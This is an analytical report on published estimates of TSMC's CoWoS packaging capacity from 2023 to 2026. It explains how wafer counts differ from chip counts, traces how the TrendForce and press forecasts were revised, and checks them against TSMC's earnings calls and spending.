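# TrendForce's estimates of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity, 2023–2026

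## What does a CoWoS capacity figure count, and who produces it?

CoWoS, short for Chip on Wafer on Substrate, is the process that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker, uses to join a processor and its memory in one package. TSMC has run it in volume since 2012. It became a bottleneck in 2023 because almost every high-end AI accelerator (a processor that trains and runs large AI models) needs it. In July 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, still called capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*).

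TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, according to the *Methodology* of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the supply of computing power for AI. The available figures come from outsiders, and those from TrendForce, a market research firm in Taipei, are among the most quoted. For example, TrendForce's *Major CSPs Aggressively Constructing AI Servers and Boosting Demand for AI Chips* (2023) gives a monthly CoWoS capacity of "12K", meaning 12,000 wafers, by the end of 2023. Which wafers such a figure counts depends on how the CoWoS process works.

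### From interposer wafer to package

Large AI models hold terabytes of parameters, and an accelerator can compute only as fast as its memory delivers them. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) eases this limit by stacking memory chips, typically eight layers on top of a controller. Each stack has a connection 1,024 bits wide, 16 times the width of an ordinary DDR5 memory module, according to *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023). The wires are millimetres long instead of centimetres, which saves energy on every bit. A circuit board or normal package base cannot carry so many wires so close together, so the processor and memory stacks sit on an interposer, a thin layer of very fine wiring that connects them. Nvidia's H100, which was sold out in 2023, has a processor of 814 square millimetres in the middle and six positions for memory stacks around it.

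*CoWoS Architecture Evolution for Next Generation HPC on 2.5D System in Package*, a 2023 conference paper by TSMC engineers Hu, Liang and colleagues, describes how TSMC assembles a CoWoS package. TSMC first makes a wafer of interposers, which contain the wiring and vertical connections. In the CoW (chip on wafer) stage, it places tested processors and HBM stacks side by side on that wafer, on solder bumps 30 to 60 micrometres apart. It then cuts the wafer into modules. In the oS (on substrate) stage, it bonds each module to a substrate, the larger base that connects the package to the circuit board.

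The wafer in "wafers per month" is the interposer wafer. The processors come from separate logic wafers, made on different production lines.

CoWoS uses more than one kind of interposer, and in CoWoS-S it is a single piece of silicon. A lithography tool can expose at most 26 by 33 millimetres (858 square millimetres) at once. The industry calls this area one reticle and uses it as a unit of package size. TSMC makes larger interposers by printing neighbouring fields that join at the edges. According to Hu and colleagues, joining more than four fields slows production, alignment at the seams is hard to control, and yield falls when a single piece of silicon is so large. Patel and colleagues add that the silicon is only 100 micrometres thick and may crack. TSMC's *CoWoS* page gives 3.3 reticles as the maximum size.

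In CoWoS-L, TSMC replaces the single large piece with small silicon bridges, embedded in a moulded layer where chips need the densest wiring, and uses coarser copper wiring elsewhere. A cheaper version, CoWoS-R, has the coarser wiring and no bridges. CoWoS-L entered volume production in 2024 at 3.5 reticles. Nvidia first used it for its Blackwell generation, which has two processor dies close to the reticle limit and eight HBM stacks, according to TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025).

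### What "wafers per month" measures

A capacity of 40,000 wafers per month means that the lines could start processing 40,000 interposer wafers, each 300 millimetres across, in a month of full operation. Epoch AI notes in a cost breakdown of Nvidia's B200 that capacity is measured in wafer starts. Output counts only working packages, and it can be lower than capacity because machines stand idle or packages fail.

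It is hard to say how much lower, because the available figures are an outsider's modelling range and a supplier's statement about its own product. Epoch AI assumed that between 65 and 95 percent of B200 packages pass, and that a failure also destroys the processor dies and memory inside. TSMC reports yields above 98 percent for its 5.5-reticle packages, according to Tom's Hardware. If TSMC's number holds across its lines, failed packages explain very little of the gap, and delay has the larger effect. A chip spends roughly eight weeks in packaging, final assembly and testing, so capacity that opens in December yields finished accelerators in February.

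Press reports often use "capacity" and "output" interchangeably. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) passes on market chatter about a monthly rate, though its headline omits "monthly". A yearly total of 200,000 wafers would be under 17,000 a month, roughly TSMC's level at the end of 2023. Not all of the capacity existed when the article appeared, because equipment makers were still waiting for TSMC to divide up the orders, and machines took at least seven to nine months to deliver.

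Floor space is an even looser measure. In June 2023 TSMC opened a packaging plant in Zhunan with enough cleanroom space for perhaps a million wafers a year, or 83,000 a month. Patel and colleagues warned that the plant had far too few tools to process that many, and that the space was also meant for packaging processes other than CoWoS. Counting only CoWoS equipment, on the other hand, can understate capacity, because TSMC can use some of its smartphone packaging equipment for certain CoWoS steps.

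Then there is the date. Most published figures are year-end rates: the monthly capacity that a line reaches in December. On a line that grows quickly, this is well above the average for the year. For the end of 2025 Epoch AI uses a range of 65,000 to 75,000 wafers per month, which multiplied by twelve would be 780,000 to 900,000 wafers. Epoch AI instead drew a straight line from each year-end figure to the next and allowed for the eight-week delay. It arrived at 580,000 to 625,000 wafers for the chips of 2025. The shortcut overshoots by around 40 percent at the midpoints. (The straight line is an assumption too, as capacity arrives in lumps when a building opens.)

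A figure may also cover more than TSMC. Outsourced assembly and test firms (OSATs) such as ASE and Amkor do related work, and ASE's subsidiary SPIL has licensed CoWoS-S from TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shifts to CoWoS-L packaging for Blackwell GPU production ramp-up*. SemiMedia's *TSMC's CoWoS monthly capacity to reach 65,000 wafers next year* (2024) mixes the two scopes in its headline, using findings from the research firm DIGITIMES Research. The 65,000 wafers are TSMC's own, while the 113 percent growth refers to world demand for CoWoS and similar processes. TrendForce's June 2023 release also mixes scopes. The 12,000 wafers are TSMC's CoWoS capacity, but the 30 to 40 percent growth it forecast for 2024 applies to "advanced packaging capacity", a wider and vaguer category.

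A figure's scope can change further when other sources cite it. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, credits TrendForce with the finding that TSMC holds about 90 percent of advanced packaging, but labels the figure "CoWoS" in its table. Because CoWoS is TSMC's own process, a 90 percent share makes sense only if the total includes licensees or rival processes, and the label does not specify which.

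### Why a wafer count is not a chip count

A 300-millimetre wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres. Dividing that by the interposer's area gives an upper limit on the number of packages per wafer. The smallest interposer below is from Nvidia's older A100, and TechSearch International (2025) puts it at about 1,600 square millimetres. The two largest are sizes that TSMC plans for 2027 and 2028, according to Tom's Hardware.

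| Interposer | Area (mm²) | Most packages per wafer, by area |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (CoWoS-S) | 1,600 | 44 |
| 3.3 reticles (largest CoWoS-S) | 2,831 | 24 |
| 3.5 reticles (first CoWoS-L) | 3,003 | 23 |
| 5.5 reticles (in production in 2026) | 4,719 | 14 |
| 9.5 reticles (planned for 2027) | 8,151 | 8 |
| 14 reticles (planned for 2028) | 12,012 | 5 |

Real counts are lower than these ceilings because rectangles leave gaps at the edge of a round wafer, and larger rectangles leave larger gaps. The ceilings also depend slightly on the area assumed for a reticle. Hu and colleagues use 830 square millimetres. TSMC's product page rounds 3.3 reticles down to about 2,700 square millimetres, which would allow 26 packages instead of 24.

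Wafers per month is a reasonable measure of how much chip area TSMC can package, but a poor measure of how many accelerators it can ship. If TSMC doubled its wafer capacity while its customers moved from 3.3-reticle to 5.5-reticle packages, the maximum number of packages would rise by only 17 percent. Computing power could still grow much faster than that, because each package would hold more silicon.

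A common mistake is to assume that a CoWoS wafer holds as many processors as a *logic* wafer. In *TSMC Adds Advanced Packaging Capacity to Meet Nvidia Demands*, Shilov reported that TSMC would process an extra 10,000 CoWoS wafers for Nvidia during 2023, and estimated that this would provide about 600,000 more GPUs, at about 60 A100 or H100 processors per wafer. Sixty is plausible for bare processor dies before defects, but an interposer also needs room for memory. At the A100's interposer size, 10,000 wafers could yield at most 440,000 packages, even with no edge losses or failures.

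Forecasters use these figures despite these difficulties because packaging has limited the supply of AI chips more than processor manufacturing has. In its 2024 study of whether AI could keep scaling through 2030, Epoch AI calculated that two million H100s would use only about 5 percent of TSMC's yearly capacity for the relevant class of logic wafers. It projected that GPU production would grow by 30 to 100 percent a year, in line with the expected growth of CoWoS and HBM. It later estimated that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips consumed over 90 percent of CoWoS capacity but about 12 percent of advanced logic production. Capacity figures also have a use in policy, because, as Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* notes, US licensing rules for exports of Nvidia's H200 to China require evidence that the sales will not reduce the capacity available to US customers.

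### TrendForce and its two channels

TrendForce began in Taipei in 2000 as DRAMeXchange, a business that tracked the memory market, and it still has a research division of that name. According to its *About Us* page, it employs more than 200 people and also covers displays, LEDs, green energy and information technology. It sells its research to subscribers and publishes summaries as press releases, through which most of its CoWoS estimates reach the public. For example, *Demand for NVIDIA’s Blackwell Platform Expected to Boost TSMC’s CoWoS Total Capacity*, from April 2024, forecast monthly capacity of nearly 40,000 wafers by the end of that year.

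The firm discloses little about how it arrives at these numbers. Its public statement on method covers all its industries in three short paragraphs. According to the statement, analysts collect first-hand data from manufacturers and "leading suppliers", examine production capacity and technology along the supply chain, and combine the results with secondary sources in their models. The statement gives no margins of error and does not mention packaging. A reader cannot tell whether the 40,000 figure is based on equipment orders, conversations with TSMC's customers or other analysts' published work.

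The mention of secondary sources also means that TrendForce's figures may not be independent of other published figures, so a match between them is weak confirmation. Similarly, Epoch AI takes its 2025 capacity figures partly from TrendForce and the industry site SemiWiki, but its *AI Chip Components* page lists both among the independent estimates that serve as cross-checks.

Since 2023 TrendForce has also run a news desk, which summarizes what newspapers, banks and companies have published. Its headlines start with "[News]", and its posts carry a notice that the desk "operates independently from our research team". For example, *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026*, from May 2026, draws on Reuters and three Taiwanese outlets. The reliability of a figure in such a post depends on the original source. TrendForce's own estimates come from its research departments, usually in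 releases whose headlines end with "Says TrendForce". The two are easy to confuse because both appear on the same website under the TrendForce name.

On 21 October 2024, for example, TrendForce's *TSMC’s CoWoS Capacity Doubles for Two Years, Still Insufficient* (2024) summarised a report by MoneyDJ, a Taiwanese financial news site, citing unnamed supply-chain sources: 35,000 to 40,000 wafers per month in 2024, 80,000 in 2025 and possibly 140,000 to 150,000 in 2026. The post credited MoneyDJ in the text and again in a note at the end. The hardware site TechPowerUp then carried the text almost word for word. The version on its forum, btarunr's *TSMC CoWoS Capacity Doubles for Two Years, Still Insufficient*, kept the references to MoneyDJ in the body but dropped the notice and the closing note, and its headline ended with ": TrendForce".

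The slip made almost no difference for 2024 and 2025, because TrendForce's researchers had published similar numbers in April. But that release stopped at 2025, so a reader who relied on the headline would credit TrendForce with a 2026 forecast of up to 150,000 wafers per month that came from MoneyDJ's unnamed sources.

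## How did the capacity estimates change from 2023 to 2026?

TrendForce published two wafer counts for TSMC's CoWoS lines early in the shortage, in June 2023 and April 2024. Its later research notes give growth rates instead. The wafer counts for the end of 2026 come from newspapers and other research firms, and have ranged from 70,000 to 150,000.

### TrendForce's own estimates

In June 2023 TrendForce reported that demand for CoWoS had risen by almost 50 percent since January, driven by Nvidia's A100 and H100. It expected TSMC to reach 12,000 wafers per month by December, and advanced packaging capacity to grow by 30 to 40 percent in 2024 if the equipment was ready.

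Growth of 30% to 40% from 12,000 wafers would give 15,600 to 16,800 at the end of 2024. In April 2024, TrendForce forecast nearly 40,000 for the same date, more than twice as much. The comparison is slightly unfair because the growth rate was for advanced packaging in general, but the earlier release gave no separate rate for CoWoS.

The April release also describes 40,000 as a 150 percent increase, which implies that capacity at the end of 2023 was about 16,000, a third more than the 12,000 forecast in June. TrendForce did not explain the difference. TSMC may have installed machines faster than expected in late 2023, or the analysts may have changed their count. Some of the gap could also be rounding, because the release gives "nearly" 40,000 in the text and "over" 150 percent in the headline. A rise of 160 percent to 38,000, for example, would imply a base of 14,600. Nenni's *CoWoS Capacity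 Set to Skyrocket by 2026* includes a series from the newsletter SEMI VISION that lists 13,000 to 16,000 for 2023, so a base somewhat above 12,000 is plausible.

TrendForce's estimate changed between the two releases because of Blackwell, Nvidia's new generation of chips. TrendForce expected Blackwell to raise demand for CoWoS and lead TSMC to plan for more capacity in 2024. It also expected slow testing of the more complex CoWoS-L process to delay significant volumes of Blackwell until the last quarter of 2024 or the first quarter of 2025. Much of the capacity that TSMC added in 2024 was therefore for chips that would ship in 2025.

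The April release forecast that capacity would nearly double again in 2025, to just under 80,000 wafers. TrendForce's *CoWoS Expected at Twofold Growth in 2025 from Demand of Blackwell* (2025), a research abstract from January, also forecast a doubling and expected CoWoS-L to exceed half of the total. Most other forecasts were lower. In August 2024, Chen and Shen's *TSMC to see CoWoS production capacity reach 60,000 wafers in 2025* gave the figure in its title, citing industry sources. TrendForce's news desk relayed forecasts of 70,000 from the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times, in *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan, Projected to Nearly Triple* (2024), and 75,000 from its competitor Economic Daily News, in *TSMC Set to Expand CoWoS Capacity to Record 75,000 Wafers in 2025* (2025).

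Later estimates suggest that TrendForce's forecast of just under 80,000, made twenty months ahead, was about right. In December 2025, Commercial Times put current capacity at 75,000 to 80,000, according to TrendForce's *TSMC's CoWoS-L/ S Reportedly Fully Booked, OSAT Partners Step up* (2025). The Chinese site Mydrivers later gave about 70,000 for 2025, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Expands Outsourcing of Key CoWoS Front-End Step to OSATs* (2026). Compared with these figures, which are also estimates, the forecast was at most about 14 percent too high.

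TrendForce's *CoWoS Drives Demand for Advanced Packaging Equipment* (August 2024) forecast that equipment sales would grow by more than 10 percent in 2024 and perhaps more than 20 percent in 2025. These rates are far below the 150 percent growth in capacity, but they measure the whole industry's yearly spending on machines, including spending by Intel and the memory makers. Even if that spending stayed flat, it would add capacity every year.

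In early 2025, the main doubt was whether customers really wanted as much capacity as they had ordered. Rumours said Nvidia would cut its orders, although Nomad76's *TSMC Reserves 70% of 2025 CoWoS-L Capacity for NVIDIA* relayed an Economic Daily News report that orders had surged. In March, TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Capacity Will Continuously Adjust to Meet Actual Demand* (2025) attributed a recent adjustment of TSMC's capacity to earlier overbooking. In a shortage, a customer who expects to receive only part of an order has a reason to order too much, which makes forecasts based on order books too high. TrendForce still expected total CoWoS demand to double in 2025, but it saw risks in the rise of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab, and in supply problems with the server racks for Blackwell.

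### Forecasts for the end of 2026

TrendForce sells its own estimates for 2026, and the free figures for that year come from other sources. TrendForce's *2026 Global AI Packaging*, a seven-page report priced at $2,000, lists the main suppliers' quarterly capacity from early 2025 to the end of 2026.

Two of these estimates come from research firms, one from DIGITIMES in June 2025 and one from IDC in Zeng's *AI Compute Boom Propels Foundry 2.0 Market to USD 360 billion* (2026). Most of the rest come from press reports that cite investors or unnamed people in the supply chain, often at second hand. *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026), from TrendForce's news desk, relays a report from Economic Daily News. Eastmoney's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026) carries a July 2026 DIGITIMES news report in Chinese. The weakest source, AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS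 Shortage* (2026), is an AI-drafted summary of an article by the Taiwanese site TechNews.

| Date of forecast | Origin | Wafers per month, 2026 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Industry sources | 70,000–80,000 | Chen and Shen |
| October 2024 | MoneyDJ | 140,000–150,000 | btarunr |
| December 2024 | Commercial Times | 90,000 | TrendForce |
| December 2024 | SEMI VISION | 90,000–110,000 | Nenni |
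| June 2025 | DIGITIMES | 88,000 | DIGITIMES |
| December 2025 | Commercial Times | 120,000–130,000 | TrendForce |
| March 2026 | IDC | 125,000 | Zeng |
| June 2026 | Economic Daily News | 120,000–140,000 | TrendForce |
| July 2026 | DIGITIMES | over 130,000 | Eastmoney |
| August 2026 | Mydrivers | 130,000–140,000 | TrendForce |
| September 2026 | TechNews | about 130,000 | AsiaAI.FYI |

Some rows do not specify December. The August 2024, October 2024, June 2026 and SEMI VISION figures are for "2026", and IDC gives a raised target without a date. Each of these is most likely a year-end rate.

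Later forecasts were not always more accurate. MoneyDJ's October 2024 range is much closer to the latest estimates than DIGITIMES's June 2025 figure, which is about a third below them. MoneyDJ's sources said that TSMC had already given equipment makers its machine requirements for 2026, and that strong demand had raised expectations from an earlier range of 100,000–120,000. However, according to the July 2026 report that Eastmoney carried, TSMC originally planned for 110,000 at the end of 2026. This suggests MoneyDJ's higher range was a high guess that proved roughly right because demand later grew.

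In the article that gives the 90,000 figure, Commercial Times also forecasts that capacity will grow by 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2026. At that rate, capacity in 2022 would have been about 17,800 wafers, more than TrendForce had forecast for the end of 2023. The growth rate and the wafer count probably came from different sources.

The low point in mid-2025 reflected worries about Nvidia. DIGITIMES expected US export restrictions to cut shipments of AI accelerators to China sharply, and growth in Nvidia's high-end GPU shipments to slow. It therefore forecast that TSMC's capacity would grow by only 26 percent in 2026 and thought a shortage relatively unlikely. According to SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025), Morgan Stanley forecast in July 2025 that world demand would be one million wafers in 2026, below the world capacity of 1.313 million that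 DIGITIMES expected, which included processes similar to CoWoS. Both underestimated demand, and CoWoS was still in short supply in 2026.

By December 2025 the forecasts had risen by around 40 percent, partly because of demand for custom chips, the accelerators that cloud companies such as Google and Amazon design for their own data centres. DIGITIMES had already expected shipments of these chips to grow by more than 40 percent in 2026, offsetting part of the loss in China. At the end of 2025 it reported that TSMC and its competitors had raised their plans for 2026 because of demand for GPUs and custom chips. In January, TMTPost's *TSMC to Raise CoWoS Capacity Targets for 2026–2027* (2026) described urgent orders from Google and other custom-chip customers.

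Packages were also getting larger. Commercial Times cited bigger processor dies and a rise from six to eight HBM stacks per package. Fewer large packages fit on each wafer, so demand for wafers increases even if the number of accelerators stays the same. TrendForce also considered larger packages a main cause of the continued shortage.

TSMC also needed floor space for the machines. In late 2024, Commercial Times estimated that TSMC's AP8 plant in Tainan had room for 40,000 to 50,000 wafers a month, but expected TSMC to use some of it for other packaging processes. By January 2026, according to TMTPost, TSMC had decided to add a second plant at AP8 and use both for CoWoS. Part of the upward revision thus came from TSMC using space for CoWoS that forecasters had expected it to use for other processes.

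From mid-2026 the forecasts range from 120,000 to 140,000. They could vary less by then because the capacity of December 2026 depended on machines that TSMC had already ordered. Chen reported in July that machines took at least seven to nine months to arrive, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* gave eight months in October. A machine ordered in July 2026 would therefore arrive in February 2027 at the earliest. But the agreement between the forecasts is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it seems, because several of these reports may rely on the same equipment makers.

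### Forecasts for 2027

The 2027 forecasts have moved even faster. In March 2026 the brokerage KGI raised its estimate for the end of 2027 from 155,000 to 170,000 wafers per month. Its supply-chain survey suggested that TSMC would convert space in the second phase of its AP7 plant from SoIC, a process for stacking chips, to CoWoS. KGI expected most of the added capacity in the second half of 2027, too late to lift that year's revenue by more than about 1 percent. Demand far exceeded what TSMC could supply, so KGI based its forecasts on supply, which was limited by land, staff, cleanrooms and construction.

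Four months later, the DIGITIMES report gave a target of about 200,000, which its sources considered low. TSMC was building almost all its new plants in round-the-clock shifts, and optimists hoped for 240,000 to 260,000 by the end of 2027. AsiaAI.FYI gives 260,000 "by 2028", which could mean the end of 2027 or up to a year later.

Server processors are a newer source of demand for CoWoS. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Morgan Stanley expected AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in many steps) to increase the need for processors and therefore AMD's use of CoWoS in 2027. In October TrendForce forecast that server processor shipments would grow by 31 percent in 2026 and more than 40 percent in 2027, but these figures include processors that do not need CoWoS. This demand probably did little to raise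 the forecasts for the end of 2026, since Morgan Stanley expected the effect in 2027.

TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (April 2026) cites TSMC's plan to expand CoWoS capacity by "over 60%" by 2027. TrendForce expects the worldwide shortage of 2.5D packaging (chips side by side on an interposer, as in CoWoS) to begin to ease slightly by then.

A 60 percent increase from the 120,000 to 140,000 wafers expected for the end of 2026 would give 192,000 to 224,000. DIGITIMES's figure of at least 200,000 falls within this range, but an increase from the midpoint of 130,000 to exactly 200,000 is only 54 percent. For both statements to be true, TSMC must either start from 125,000 or less, or end above 200,000.

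But TrendForce did not say which capacity figure the 60 percent increase starts from. It could also start from the 75,000 to 80,000 of late 2025, with "by 2027" meaning by the beginning of that year. Capacity would then reach 120,000 to 128,000, which matches what Commercial Times and IDC expected for the end of 2026. The first reading seems more natural for a statement about 2027, but its match with DIGITIMES cannot confirm it, because the second reading matches other forecasts just as well. None of the five releases at the top of TrendForce's press page in early November 2026 updates the figure.

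### Yearly totals

Some sources count wafers per year, which can be used to check the monthly rates. In April 2026 Commercial Times cited institutional investors who expected TSMC's capacity to reach about 1.3 million wafers in 2026 and perhaps 2 million in 2027, according to TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Wafer ASP Reportedly Nears 7nm* (2026). A year-end rate of 130,000 wafers a month equals 1.56 million a year, 20 percent more than the 2026 estimate. Both figures can be right because capacity grew during the year.

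The table below uses Epoch AI's straight-line method, which multiplies the average of the opening and closing monthly rates by twelve, but leaves out the allowance for the eight-week delay. The monthly rates for 2023 and 2024 come from SEMI VISION, those for 2025 and 2026 cover the range of press estimates above, and the 2027 rate is DIGITIMES's minimum. The IDC totals for 2024 and 2025 come from *Global Semiconductor Market to Grow by 15% in 2025, Driven by AI* (2024), and the two later IDC totals come from an undated forecast.

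| Year | Opening rate | Closing rate | Straight-line total | IDC | Commercial Times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 13,000–16,000 | 35,000–40,000 | 288,000–336,000 | 330,000 | – |
| 2025 | 35,000–40,000 | 70,000–80,000 | 630,000–720,000 | 660,000 | – |
| 2026 | 70,000–80,000 | 120,000–140,000 | 1.14–1.32 million | 1.08 million | 1.3 million |
| 2027 | 120,000–140,000 | 200,000 | 1.92–2.04 million | 1.47 million | 2 million |

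Commercial Times's figure of 1.3 million wafers for 2026 is close to the top of the range. To reach it from a starting rate of 80,000 wafers a month, TSMC would have to finish the year at about 137,000 a month or add much of the new capacity early in the year. The newspaper's figure of 2 million for 2027 fits a year-end rate of around 200,000 a month, even if TSMC doesn't add most of the capacity early.

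IDC's totals fit well for 2024 and 2025 but are too low afterwards. Its 2027 total of 1.47 million wafers averages 122,500 a month, less than the 125,000 that Zeng, an IDC analyst, gave as TSMC's raised target in March 2026. IDC most likely made the lower forecast before TSMC raised its plans.

DIGITIMES's June 2025 forecast also gives about 1.3 million wafers for 2026, but that figure covers the whole world, while Commercial Times's covers TSMC alone. Of DIGITIMES's 1.313 million wafers, 28 percent are for processes similar to CoWoS, which leaves about 945,000. Its monthly figures for TSMC, about 70,000 at the end of 2025 and 88,000 a year later, give almost the same total, 948,000, if the increase is linear. Commercial Times's figure for TSMC is therefore more than a third higher than DIGITIMES's.

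## Do TSMC's own statements bear out the figures and the shortage?

TSMC's statements are consistent with TrendForce's wafer counts, but they would also be consistent with much higher or lower counts. The statements are better evidence of the shortage. TSMC's executives have repeatedly pushed back the date when they expect it to end.

### What TSMC has said about growth

In April 2024, C.C. Wei said TSMC's CoWoS capacity would "probably more than double this year" but still fall short of demand, according to the transcript of the *Q1 2024 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2024). TSMC then aimed to double it again in 2025.

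By late 2025 Wei was less forthcoming. In TSMC's *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025), Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan recalled the doubling and asked how much capacity TSMC would add in 2026. Wei said TSMC would probably give the real number in 2026. In January 2026 Laura Chen of Citi asked about the plans for packaging, and finance chief Wendell Huang gave packaging's share of revenue and capital spending (TSMC, 2026). Neither answer included a wafer count.

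TSMC gave its longer-range growth rates at its technology symposiums, where it presents its plans to customers. In May 2024 it said CoWoS capacity would grow by over 60 percent a year to 2026. In May 2026 it put the growth at over 80 percent a year for 2022 to 2027.

### Which wafer counts fit those rates?

TrendForce's figures pass the first test. They start at about 16,000 wafers per month at the end of 2023, grow 2.5 times in 2024, and roughly double in 2025.

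This is a weak test, though, because "more than double" only sets a minimum. Starting from 16,000, two doublings give at least 64,000 at the end of 2025. That rules out the 60,000 that industry sources forecast in August 2024, but not the forecasts of 70,000 and 75,000. Starting from the 12,000 that TrendForce first expected for 2023, the minimum is 48,000, which all these forecasts exceed. Wei also did not specify whether he was comparing two Decembers or two full years.

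The May 2024 plan is an even looser minimum. Growth of 60 percent a year for three years multiplies capacity by 1.6³, or about 4.1. From 16,000 wafers at the end of 2023, that gives 66,000 at the end of 2026, about half of the 120,000 to 140,000 in the latest forecasts. If TSMC was counting from 2022, the multiple is 6.6, but from a smaller base, so an assumed 8,000 wafers would become 52,000. To get from 16,000 to the latest forecasts, capacity had to roughly double every year.

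The plan also fits badly with TSMC's other targets. Doubling capacity in 2024 and again in 2025 already multiplies it by four, so a total multiple of 4.1 would leave growth of only 2 percent for 2026. TSMC probably did not expect CoWoS growth to nearly stop that year. More likely, "over 60 percent" was a figure it was sure to beat.

The May 2026 rate covers five years, so small differences in the starting point or the rate matter more. TSMC has not disclosed its 2022 capacity. The table shows what monthly capacity would be at the end of 2027 under different assumptions.

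| Assumed capacity, end of 2022 | At 80% a year | At 85% a year | At 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 113,000 | 130,000 | 149,000 |
| 8,000 | 151,000 | 173,000 | 198,000 |
| 10,000 | 189,000 | 217,000 | 248,000 |

All nine results are consistent with "over 80 percent". Starting from 8,000 wafers, reaching the DIGITIMES figure of 200,000 requires growth of about 90 percent a year, and reaching the optimists' 260,000 requires about 100 percent. TSMC would probably have said so if it expected its capacity to double every year, which counts slightly against the highest forecasts.

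The lowest results are unlikely for a different reason. A compound rate depends only on capacity in the first and last years, and CoWoS capacity has grown faster than a steady 80 percent a year. Growing at that rate from 8,000 wafers, it would reach 84,000 at the end of 2026, well below current forecasts. If capacity is about 130,000 by then, reaching only 151,000 at the end of 2027 would mean growth of 16 percent in a year when TSMC is rushing to build packaging plants. So either the 2022 base was above 8,000 or TSMC again chose a rate that it expected to beat.

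### Revenue and spending

TSMC's accounts allow a rough check that does not depend on an undisclosed base. TSMC says advanced packaging made up about 8 percent of its revenue in 2024 and slightly over 10 percent in 2025, when total revenue grew 35.9 percent in US dollars. Packaging revenue therefore grew by around 70 percent, but because the shares are rounded, the true figure could be from about 60 to 90 percent.

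That is less than the doubling in yearly CoWoS wafers that IDC estimated for 2025. The two are compatible, because advanced packaging also includes processes for smartphone chips, which probably grew more slowly. If CoWoS revenue doubled and the rest stayed flat, CoWoS would have made up about 70 percent of packaging revenue in 2024. But prices and product mix also affect revenue, so this check could detect only a large error in the wafer counts.

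TSMC's capital spending is also consistent with the estimates. In April 2024 TSMC set aside about 10 percent of a budget of $28 billion to $32 billion, or roughly $3 billion, for advanced packaging, testing, mask making and other items. In July 2026 the share was 10 to 20 percent of $60 billion to $64 billion, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). That is $6 billion to $13 billion, at least about twice as much. Circulating estimates suggest that TSMC added about 24,000 wafers of monthly capacity in 2024 and is adding around 55,000 in 2026, or 2.3 times as many. The spending is large enough to make that believable, although TSMC does not separate CoWoS from the other items.

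### When was the shortage supposed to end?

| Date of statement | Speaker | Expected relief |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Mark Liu, then chairman | In about 18 months (March 2025) |
| July 2024 | C.C. Wei | 2026 |
| April 2025 | C.C. Wei | "Balance" in 2026, a word Wei withdrew in July 2025 |
| January 2026 | C.C. Wei | A narrower gap in 2028–2029 |
| October 2026 | C.C. Wei | No date |

Liu's forecast failed even though TSMC more than doubled its capacity between the end of 2023 and the start of 2025. Wei's hope for 2026 failed in the same way. The plan TSMC had announced two months before Wei expressed that hope implied at least 66,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. TSMC is on course for about twice that minimum and still cannot meet demand.

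TSMC denied the rumours of early 2025 that Nvidia was cutting its orders. TrendForce's overbooking explanation is compatible with the denial, because a customer can trim an inflated order and still want more capacity than it receives.

In July 2026 Wei spoke openly about inflated demand, telling analysts that every customer tells the truth about its needs, but "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC therefore makes its own estimate of demand and checks the progress of its customers' data centres so that chips do not end up in storage. The shortfall Wei describes is presumably measured against this estimate, not the sum of all requests, which makes the claim of a shortage more credible.

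TSMC spoke of CoWoS supply and demand coming into "balance" for only one quarter. In TSMC's *Q2 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025), Hariharan asked whether this would still happen by 2026. Wei said that listeners had misunderstood the remark and that TSMC was trying to "narrow the gap", a phrase he used again in October 2025 and January 2026.

Demand was rising faster than TSMC had expected. During 2025 it forecast that revenue from AI accelerators would grow by about 45 percent a year from 2024 to 2029, reaching 6.4 times its 2024 level. In January 2026 TSMC raised the annual rate to the mid-to-high fifties, or nine to ten times the 2024 level by 2029. The forecast for 2029 had risen by about half within a year, though some of that increase could come from higher prices. In July Wei declined to give a new rate and said only that growth was "stronger and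 stronger and stronger".

In July 2026 Wei made the strongest statement so far. Besides the "extremely tight" that Wang reported, he said that packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He was answering a question about EMIB-T, a competing packaging technology from Intel, which he welcomed as a way to take some of the load off TSMC. A supplier has reason to exaggerate a shortage, since scarcity supports prices, but much less reason to tell customers that a competitor's product would help them. In October, however, Wei said that TSMC did not intend to leave business to others, according to 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, a report by the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

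Economic Daily News was more optimistic in June 2026. In a report relayed by TrendForce's news desk, it expected the gap between CoWoS supply and demand to narrow from 20 percent to 10 percent. Even if the forecast is right, the relief would be partial. If customers want 100 wafers and TSMC can supply 80, they are 20 wafers short. If demand then doubles to 200 and the gap halves to 10 percent, TSMC supplies 180, and customers are still 20 wafers short. To halve the gap while demand is growing, TSMC has to expand capacity faster than demand grows. If demand rose 50 percent, for example, it would need about 69 percent more capacity.

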